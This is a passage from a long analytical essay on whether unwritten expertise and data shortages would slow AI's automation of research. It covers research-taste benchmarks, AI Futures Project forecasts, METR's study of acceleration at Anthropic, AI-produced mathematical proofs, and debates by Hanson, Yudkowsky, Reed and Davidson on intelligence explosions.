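The same division appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

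So the models do best when somebody has set the problem and each result comes back soon enough to correct the next attempt. They do worse when they have to predict which ideas will be worth pursuing. With enough chips, a laboratory could partly compensate by trying many mediocre ideas at small scale and keeping the few that work, but not for ideas that have to be tested near full scale.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

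The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the best-known forecasting model in this area, treats taste as the second of two skills that AI has to acquire before it can do research unaided. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

The model has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can do all of a company's programming. In the second, AI's taste improves until it equals that of the best human researcher. The group calls this AI a "superhuman AI researcher", and people are no longer needed for the work. The third stage ends with superintelligence. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but it helps less as the company runs short of chips to run them. Better taste then matters more, because it gets more out of each experiment.

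The better AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated, the less it has to improve and the shorter the second stage is. The model's fastest scenarios usually depend on what the group calls a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability take less time than the one before. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, which is the same condition as in Jones's equation, with taste in place of extra researchers.

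When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into this model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that a three-month doubling time measured over less than a year will continue, and that skill on eight small tasks carries over to frontier research.

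### How the forecasts moved

With the model it published in December 2025, the group forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than with its previous model, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, gave a median of late 2029 for the automated coder. Eli Lifland, another member, gave mid-2032, about a year and a half later than the model's own result, because he thought the model probably contained mistakes and left out data shortages.

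In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the speed they had described in the *AI 2027* scenario. They later raised that figure to about 75 per cent. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had brought his median forecast forward to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. The December model had relied on the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, and that length was now growing faster. Anthropic reported that it was doubling roughly every four months instead of every seven.

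In August the group changed its method more than its dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had come to doubt that anyone could say what task length corresponds to an automated coder, so they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2 times, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and again gives the spring of 2028. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves because of early results from TasteVal.

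The large change came in November, after METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. A month earlier, Google had reported no significant speed-up of its own.

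Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI must therefore be speeding up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its rate without AI. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4 per cent. The mistake seemed to be the assumption that AI would help only modestly until coding was fully automated, which had pushed the forecast dates back in December 2025.

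The update reports that all its contributors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. When they kept only the full-model runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date was as early as February 2027.

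These dates depend on evidence that outsiders can't examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

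The share of the acceleration due to AI is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli's formula makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, chips account for 45 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If the share were exactly half, a doubled pace would mean that AI alone was speeding progress up about 1.4 times, a result much less improbable under the model. Separating AI's contribution from that of chips matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which the extra chips would not be available.

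### Would human direction be enough?

Anthropic argues that its research would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research taste. It says that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If people only set the direction, which is a few per cent of the work, and Claude did the rest, each researcher could direct far more research.

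The findings of Gundlach and colleagues count against the first half of this argument. If two changes account for most of the gain they could explain, researchers may have spent most of their effort on steady tinkering that did not produce most of the progress. But the gains from those two changes were so large partly because companies kept building bigger models, which is the kind of incremental work Anthropic has in mind.

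The second half is right that progress would speed up but doesn't show that the speed-up would keep compounding. Suppose that setting direction takes 5 per cent of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly. Each researcher can then direct at most 20 times as much work as before, however good the AI gets at the rest. In the formula Tadepalli uses, with no additional chips, 20 times the labour makes software progress about five times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but without more people to set direction or more chips, the pace would then begin to fall, as it does in Jones's equation once research effort stops growing.

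Anthropic may already be some way towards such a ceiling. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, since larger training runs also contribute to it. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, researchers' labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because the easier ideas have been used up. Anthropic's staff informally report that they are about twelve times as productive.

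A twelvefold gain is possible only if the work that still needs people originally took up no more than a twelfth of their time. If it took up 5 per cent, they could gain at most a further factor of 1.7. If it took up 1 per cent, they could gain a further factor of eight. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but a ceiling of this kind might not be visible until a company was close to it.

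There are early signs of where tacit knowledge could slow AI research. Anthropic reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and that its staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Choosing which to pursue is a matter of taste, so good judgement becomes more valuable as execution gets easier.

People could also do this work faster without handing all of it to AI. A researcher who receives three well-argued proposals, with the weak ones already removed, can decide in minutes what used to take her a week of reading. Acceleration could continue as long as AI kept reducing the time each decision takes. But the models would have to discard the right proposals, and in the tests of 2026 the best of them agreed with experienced researchers about which of two proposals was worse only 60 per cent of the time.

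## Mathematics: research that needs no laboratory

AI researchers depend on unwritten judgement and also have to wait for experiments, so it is hard to tell which of the two is the constraint. Mathematicians also have a great deal of unwritten expertise, but they need no laboratory. They sometimes compute examples, which rarely takes a machine long, and the rest of their work is thinking. If unwritten expertise alone could keep AI out of research, it should have done so in mathematics.

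### What mathematicians leave out of their papers

The geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, described this expertise in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). Someone who proves an important theorem, he wrote, can often explain the proof to a colleague in the same subfield within minutes. A lecture on it takes an hour, and the written proof fills a paper of 15 or 20 pages that the colleague would need hours or even days to read. Conversation is faster because mathematicians can draw pictures, gesture and dwell on whatever the other person finds difficult, whereas the author of a paper has to translate her ideas into symbols that the reader must then translate back.

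Some ideas that everyone in a mathematical field accepts have no written source. As a graduate student, Thurston distrusted such ideas, but when he asked about one, people could explain it or send him to someone who could. He also learned that experts knew some published theorems were false. He concluded that mathematical knowledge was held in the minds and social life of the people working on a topic, and that the documents were "not really primary".

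Thurston thought he had once damaged a field by leaving too much out of his papers. Early in his career he proved results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, faster than he could write them up. His papers relied on background that newcomers didn't have. Students stayed away, and within a few years most people had left the subject, although many interesting questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to write down how he actually thought, in notes he sent to about 1,200 people. Readers told him the notes were beautiful, but that a seminar could spend three weeks working out the details of one section.

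Thurston had a reason to stress what papers omit. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was answering an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn that had used his work as an example of speculative mathematics. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn held that the ultimate goal of proof is the written record, and suggested that his analysis might fit other sciences better. Thurston thought documents came much closer to keeping a field alive in some algebraic areas than in geometry, where it is hard to write down how people think. If he was right, an AI that learned from papers should have the most trouble with geometry.

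### What AI proved in 2026

Models' scores on mathematical tests rose quickly. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes FrontierMath as a benchmark of problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5 was run on the benchmark 32 times, the share of problems it had solved at least once seemed to level off below 50 per cent. All the models Epoch AI had tried had together solved 57 per cent, and the article estimated that more runs would never get them to 70. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) reports that models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The scores are not strictly comparable, because in June Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, which raised scores generally, according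 to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). OpenAI helped to pay for the benchmark and has access to part of it.

Benchmark problems have known answers, which may have ended up in a model's training data. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians avoided this by setting ten problems from their own unpublished work. An OpenAI model solved about five of them, according to *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026). Checking was still slow then, and OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that without expert review it was hard to tell whether an attempt was correct.

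On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

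The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three included code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 45 per cent of the 722 did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, apparently because OpenAI published before finishing the code.

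Thurston's doubts about documents applied most to geometry. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem close to his own field, by constructing a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, and the six accompanying papers extend the result to infinitely many. Papers on geometry evidently contain enough for a model to produce some first-rate results. Geometry might still be harder for models than algebra, and comparing their success rates in the two fields would test this better than one success does.

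### Who did what on one algorithm

On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight, such as length or price, that connects every point in a network. In a town, it could be the layout that joins every house with the least cable. An algorithm runs in linear time if doubling the size of the network only doubles the work.

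Researchers had come extremely close to a solution. They had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices, and one without random choices that was slower than linear by a factor that grows extremely slowly. They had even proved that a particular algorithm was the fastest possible, but they couldn't say how fast it was. Finding a linear-time algorithm that made no random choices had been a major open problem for decades. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on it, according to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

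According to the paper's statement, which Aaronson quotes, the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Khanna, Putterman and Song then carefully verified the argument, and afterwards simplified and clarified it. In June, in an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao had predicted large collaborations in which people would do the creative parts and AI most of the technical drudgery. Here the model did the creative part. But it didn't have to identify an important problem, because textbooks had been pointing this one out for years.

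Other papers from the same month divided the work differently. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) began with the kind of remark Thurston had in mind. A colleague told the author in conversation that an algorithm from one of his papers also worked when a program can learn about a network only by asking for the total weight of the links between two groups of points. The author wondered whether this could lead to a new method and asked GPT-6 Astra to try. The model quickly wrote out a proof of the colleague's claim and identified the main remaining obstacle. The colleague's knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, so one sentence was enough to pass it on, first to the author and then to the model.

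Mathematicians increasingly credit AI in their papers. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4 per cent of new mathematics preprints in a large online archive acknowledged using AI in April 2026. By August the share had risen to 25 per cent, and 6 per cent of new preprints credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

### Why the gaps in the record mattered so little

A reader with enough time and ability can fill in what a mathematical paper leaves out, because each step has to follow from the ones before. The laser builders couldn't have worked out where the Canadians' capacitor stood by reasoning alone.

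Fermat's Last Theorem was a demanding test of this. Thurston had used Andrew Wiles's proof of it to show how mathematicians come to believe a result, since experts accepted the high-level ideas long before anybody could check the details. To check the proof by computer, in Lean, someone has to spell out every step that experts take for granted. In 1994 Thurston considered such formal proofs out of reach for the time being. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed one, which ran to 13 million lines of code. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the model followed a written account from 1995 and had to build up several other theories that the argument depends on. The model needed the written account, but it evidently didn't need to attend seminars with the people who wrote it.

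Models can also reach a result without the specialists' methods. On the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture from the late 1970s. It holds that the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, is fundamentally harder to calculate than a similar quantity called the determinant. Specialists had pursued this question through a research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory. Aaronson notes that neither proof uses it and that both finish with one of the oldest techniques in the subject. The proofs therefore did not depend on whatever unwritten knowledge those specialists had.

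Automatic checking makes it practical to attempt many problems even when most attempts fail. Suppose a model writes a plausible proof for each of 4,000 problems and an expert needs a week to judge each one. Judging them all would take one person about 80 years, and at OpenAI's success rate ten of every eleven proofs would fail. If a computer does the checking, the failures use only computing time. A company can also reward a model during training for every proof that the computer accepts, which gives it far more practice than any student gets. By November outsiders could check proofs cheaply too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify a paper. But more than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code, so automatic checking can't be the whole explanation.

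Unwritten expertise did not keep AI from solving research problems in mathematics, which counts against treating tacit knowledge as a general barrier to automated research. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because answers are quick to check and reasoning can fill gaps in the written record. In biology, a single check can take years, and sometimes only a new experiment can supply a fact missing from a paper.

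### What people still contributed

People had chosen most of the problems. One of them was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about which problems a quantum computer could solve much faster than an ordinary one. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls that he and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009, and that an attempted proof ten years later turned out to be wrong. A well-known open problem already reflects a good deal of expert judgement, because someone noticed that the question mattered, stated it precisely, and worked out what would follow from an answer. The results of 2026 are much weaker evidence on whether a model could have asked such questions. Asking them is close to the part of research taste on which models did worst in AI laboratories.

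A person also has to make sure that the computer has checked the right theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this at once. But the statement of a vast theorem about finite groups rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the crucial ones. Choosing definitions that other people can build on also takes judgement. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put the subject into Lean but fear that a hasty one would do lasting damage. Thurston had already warned that this is difficult because many small choices of definition have to fit together.

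Thurston considered understanding the real product of mathematics. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to many hard problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages that Aaronson (2026) reproduces in *The Mathocalypse*, she called the central construction "alien craziness" and found the paper unreadable without an AI's help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra to state one of the key claims, it pieced the answer together from passages throughout the paper. Lean had accepted this proof, but hardly anyone had yet understood any of the new ones.

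This resembles what happened with foliations, with a model in the place of the young Thurston. In a post quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he later wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians". If he was right, many correct but unreadable proofs could leave a field with more theorems and fewer people able to extend them. That would slow human mathematicians, but it need not slow AI research on mathematics as much, because a later model can build on a theorem that no person has understood, and perhaps also on the record of how an earlier model found it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. For the rest, outsiders have the finished proofs without the dead ends, which puts them in much the same position as the laser builders. OpenAI can keep the full record for training its next model.

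## The dispute over whether AI trained in a data centre could master other work

In most jobs, no computer can check the result, and few people have written down how they do the work. Suppose an AI company automates its own research, and the automated researchers make years of progress in months without leaving the data centre. They might produce an AI that could quickly learn to run a hospital ward or a chip factory, or one that was extraordinary at AI research and little else. If the AI could learn other work quickly, unwritten knowledge would mostly delay its use. If it needed long practice in each job to become good at it, the slow spread of AI would also hold back what AI could do.

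### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the value of content

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated an early version of this question in 2008, in blog posts later collected as an eBook. Yudkowsky expected that an AI would one day take only weeks or hours to make itself far smarter than anything else around. He thought intelligence came mostly from a good general design, which he called architecture. In a live debate in 2011, he estimated that about ten insights were still missing. He also guessed that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind roughly as smart as a person's.

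Hanson thought that powerful insights were rare and that ability rested mostly on "content", the huge stock of separate discoveries and habits that people have built up. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that humans outcompete other animals because of their brain architecture, even though those animals have been competing for millions of years longer. Hanson responded by imagining people with better-designed brains living by themselves in a forest. He said the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has accumulated so much more knowledge.

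Hanson's view led him to admire Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In a 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, he agreed with its founder, Douglas Lenat, that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Somebody would have to give them enough facts before they could read and learn for themselves. One reader asked whether an AI might learn directly from Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web instead of Cyc. Hanson expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before AIs that could make sense of ordinary writing. Language models later learned from ordinary writing without Cyc.

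About fifteen years later the blogger 1a3orn judged the debate in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. 1a3orn concluded that Yudkowsky had been right about Cyc, but that Hanson had done better on computing power, which mattered much more than Yudkowsky expected, and on whether one AI project could use another's improvements. 1a3orn found the evidence on content mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without content. In Hanson's favour, GPT-4, a much more general system, had learned from a large fraction of everything people have written, and the paper on PaLM 2, a Google language model, credited 18 authors for the data, more than for the architecture.

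Language models succeeded because they combined a fairly simple general method with an enormous amount of human content. Their success therefore can't show whether AI could master work where the content was never written down.

### Reed's case for practice in the world

Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May, that automating AI research would not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Reed expects that an AI improving itself in isolation would keep improving on the tests inside the data centre but still perform disappointingly outside it.

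Reed first argues that models seem to get good at what their makers let them practise, which would explain why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Companies now do much of this training in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. According to Mechanize, a start-up that builds them, each takes an engineer about a week to build and corrects a single weakness that somebody noticed in a leading model. Reed sees no reason why models' skills should stop being uneven once AI does the research.

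He then argues that for most tasks the data needed for practice don't exist. Programmers leave their work on the internet, whereas negotiators and managers mostly leave descriptions and advice. Reed compares training a model on those to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says Claude could write persuasively about the card game Dominion but didn't play it very well. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, making models as good at coding as they are now would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Most other work is in that position today, so even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would have almost nothing to learn from.

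AI researchers could try to simulate the missing data, but Reed gives two reasons why this would fail. First, without access to the real task, they couldn't tell whether a simulation was teaching the right thing. Even in software, where checking is comparatively easy, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. The second reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only when they choose between real products, so nobody, however intelligent, could put it into a simulation beforehand.

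Reed concludes that AI companies will have to send their models out to do ordinary work, and that the models will become good at it only by doing it. He accepts that software and some legal and marketing work are exceptions, because an AI company can be its own customer there. A company could also build factories and pay workers to wear cameras, but that would be expensive and would again tie progress in AI to the speed of the physical economy.

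The claim about missing data is convincing for today's models, but it doesn't show that the data would take long to collect. An apprentice also starts without data on the job and gets it by standing next to someone who does it. The argument from Hayek applies to human entrepreneurs too, and many of them learn what their customers want from a few attempts. Reed's example is a twelve-hour board game that he rarely plays. He plans for weeks, and his plans collapse within about five minutes. He would presumably plan better if he played more often, and a better learner would need fewer games. So Reed makes a good case that some learning has to happen in the world, but how much depends on how efficiently an AI can learn.

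### Deployment as a way of learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects AI to gain much of its ability at work, but for a different reason. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) wrote that models were held back because they did not learn on the job. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel compared a model that forgets each session to a series of students who each get one attempt and then write notes for the next. He doubted that any notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker's music.

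Once models can learn as they work, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Copies of one model would do different jobs all over the economy and combine what they learned, so a single AI would in effect learn every job at once. He thinks this might produce a superintelligence quite rapidly, even if nobody discovered a better algorithm after that. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

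In the intelligence explosion Patel describes, the spread of AI drives progress. Reed goes further and doubts that researchers could even develop a good method of learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to try it on. He quotes Herbie Bradley, an AI policy researcher who writes the blog AI Pathways, warning against treating AI companies "as a black box separate from the world". Reed also credits Bradley with the point that AI may change the work it enters. If AI drafted every contract, for instance, lawyers might spend their time checking the drafts, and no earlier record of legal work would show how to do that well.

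AI may learn less from each new deployment as the number of deployments grows. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their clients and the next thousand to learn less. He doubted that the millionth would often see something important that all the others had missed. If he is right, a company could get much of the benefit from a fairly small number of well-chosen workplaces, and the need for deployment would be less of an obstacle than Reed suggests.

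If models learned mainly from use, companies would still lose experience by keeping their best models to themselves. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public only in June. A rival that released a weaker model in February would have gained four months of experience from public use.

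### Davidson's distinction between a network and a learning method

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the simulation of a software intelligence explosion, agrees that trained networks transfer poorly. A network that has learned chess is useless at Go, for example. But the method that trained it may work for both games, as it did for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. Likewise, the transformer was designed to process text but also worked for images, sound and robot control.

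Automated AI researchers would therefore only have to find a learning method with high sample efficiency, rather than teach their model every job in the data centre. The model could learn each job later from no more experience than a person needs. Davidson thinks workers could record enough of that experience in a few months.

This puts his view closer to Reed's than the two titles suggest. Both think an AI needs real data from a job before it can do the job well. They disagree about how much data it needs and whether researchers could find such an efficient learner before the AI had done much real work.

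Forethought estimates that a language model now learns from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. Even if each year's worth of progress cut the data requirement tenfold, closing this gap would take five or six years' worth. A fast software explosion might produce that much progress, but nobody knows whether sample efficiency is improving nearly that fast. Reed cites researchers who attribute most of the past gains in AI efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. Davidson finds it plausible that better data explain a large part of those gains, and he is unsure whether training from scratch will ever become as efficient as human learning.

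Davidson places more hope in other methods. A model already learns efficiently from material that its user supplies during a session, although less flexibly than a person and not for nearly as long. He expects this to improve greatly if models can build their own internal representations instead of writing everything in words. A model could also generate practice material from a small amount of real data. And if everything based on current networks failed, huge numbers of AI researchers could search for new approaches. Human brains prove that efficient learning is possible, though they don't show how long it would take to find a way for AI to do it.

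### When the human record runs out

The intelligence explosion itself might run short of data, since AI research also depends on what humans have recorded. Davidson follows Bradley in distinguishing three things AI companies might lack, which are quantity (more examples of a familiar kind), quality (better examples) and coverage (examples of skills missing from the data altogether). He dismisses quantity as a bottleneck because a software explosion means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

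A more serious problem is that training data may not cover new methods. Models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. If AI researchers replaced it with something better, none of that material would describe the replacement. Later models could read the paper announcing it, but current models need far more than one paper to learn a method well. They might therefore do worse research with the new method than with the old one, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". A company could address this by having AI generate a large and varied set of examples, or by improving sample efficiency, but either would take time and computing power.

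The quality of training data becomes harder to improve once AI is better than the experts. At present a company can buy better examples from people who have the skill. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for it. Once no human is good enough to hire, AI would have to produce demonstrations better than any it had seen, for example by thinking about each one for much longer. Davidson thinks this is feasible because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Data in many areas are already close to the level of the best experts, and if progress there has not slowed, running out of better human examples may have little effect.

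He expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Each step might take 50 per cent longer than it otherwise would and still be faster than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion, though this is a judgement and not derived from a model.

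The reasoning depends on the burden being about the same at every step. That may be true once the human record is no longer useful to AI, but until then the burden would probably grow, because each new method makes a little more of the record obsolete. If each doubling of efficiency would otherwise take 0.7 times as long as the last, the burden would have to grow by more than 43 per cent with every doubling to cancel the acceleration, which seems unlikely. But in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, using their median values, each of the first few doublings takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. A burden that grew by slightly more than 3 per cent each time would then stop progress from accelerating, at least until the record had lost all its value or the AI had become a better learner.

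Davidson also concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and therefore the start of any explosion. AI has plenty of examples of code to learn from but few of research taste. If reinforcement learning continues to transfer poorly, a company might have to build training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, or record its researchers' screens.

### How far reinforcement learning transfers

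Most of the public evidence on this is indirect. Reed wrote in May 2026 that companies had been scaling up reinforcement learning for well over a year without showing that it did more than improve one skill at a time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful, saying in August 2025 that his company had some evidence about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release.

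Patel also notes that the companies pay for environments that teach a model to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, although nobody needs consultants' slide-making skills to automate AI research. He infers that the companies expect their models to remain poor at learning on the job. But they might buy the same environments because they need money. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that a company trying to automate AI research has reason to automate other work only to earn revenue or attract investment. If so, models would be bad at much ordinary work partly because nobody had yet made a serious effort to teach it.

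The same essay predicts that reinforcement learning will start to improve AI on tasks it wasn't trained for, though less broadly than training on internet text did between 2019 and 2023, because the remaining skills are more specialised and have less in common. If so, some skills would still have to be taught piecemeal, but each piece of training would address more than one weakness.

All this evidence concerns what trained networks can do outside their training, and Davidson already accepts that they generalise badly. It is more relevant to how soon AI research could be automated than to whether an efficient learning method, once found, would work in a hospital.

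### Can researchers choose a learning method on digital tasks?

AlphaZero is weaker evidence for Davidson than it first appears. Chess and Go have exact rules, so a computer can simulate them perfectly and tell at once who has won. This let the program play as many games against itself as it needed. Its success shows that one method can learn both games when practice is unlimited, but most jobs don't allow unlimited practice.

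The transformer is a better example because it works on such different kinds of data, but it needs far more data than a person does. A method can work in a new field and still be very inefficient there, so neither example shows that sample efficiency carries over from one field to another. Both examples are also famous successes, and a fair test would include the often forgotten learning methods that did well on one kind of task and then failed on others.

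Davidson's evidence for efficient transfer is the human brain, which evolution shaped for hunting and gathering and people now use for string theory and accountancy. AI companies would have an advantage over evolution, since they could deliberately look for methods that transfer and could measure the results. But four months before Davidson's essay, Reed had pointed out that evolution had a varied set of real problems to work with, which a sealed data centre wouldn't have. People also designed modern jobs for other people to learn, so it is no surprise that human brains can learn them. An AI that learns differently might find some of them much harder.

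The distinction between networks and methods also blurs in one of Davidson's most promising cases, where a model learns from material in a session. Its learning method is stored in the trained network, so whether that method works in unfamiliar fields depends partly on how well the network generalises. Davidson acknowledges that this is an in-between case. He expects a future network to hold general ways of learning, while its temporary internal state holds the newly learned skills.

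Davidson proposes a test of transfer in which researchers would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then try it on very different ones, such as an online fantasy game, specialist accounting software and an antiquated government computer system, as well as a few jobs in the physical world. They would then revise the method and repeat the process. The most informative measurement would be how much practice the AI needed on each unfamiliar task. If a method that halved the practice needed in mathematics also roughly halved it in accounting software and on a hospital ward, Davidson's argument would be much stronger. He gives no results from such a test.

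The procedure is vulnerable to Goodhart's law. If researchers keep revising a method until it does well on the test tasks, those tasks gradually become part of what they are optimising for, so the researchers would need a steady supply of new ones. AI could invent many, but tasks invented in a data centre might all leave out the same features of real work.

Even so, choosing a learning method takes much less contact with the world than mastering every job. Suppose a company compares two methods on 30 varied real jobs and one of them does better on 24. If the methods were equally good, a given one would do better on at least 24 jobs less than once in a thousand such comparisons. The company could therefore choose a method without collecting data on thousands of occupations. The result would be reliable only for jobs similar to those in the sample, so the 30 would have to include hands-on and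 social work as well as office work.

Real trials take time, however. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's efficiency takes eight months of research, that each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and that every doubling also requires a one-month trial in real workplaces. From the seventh doubling onwards, the trial would take longer than the research, and progress would settle towards one doubling a month. Efficiency would already have risen 64-fold before the seventh doubling began. Researchers could reduce the delay by testing only every third or fourth version in workplaces and relying on digital tests in between, but they might then spend months on a method that fails in real use.

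AI research suggests that this risk is real. The training method that Anthropic's agents discovered did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and tests on small models would have understated the transformer's advantage. The gap between digital tasks and work on a hospital ward is larger than the gap between small and full-sized models.

### Does efficient learning have to come first?

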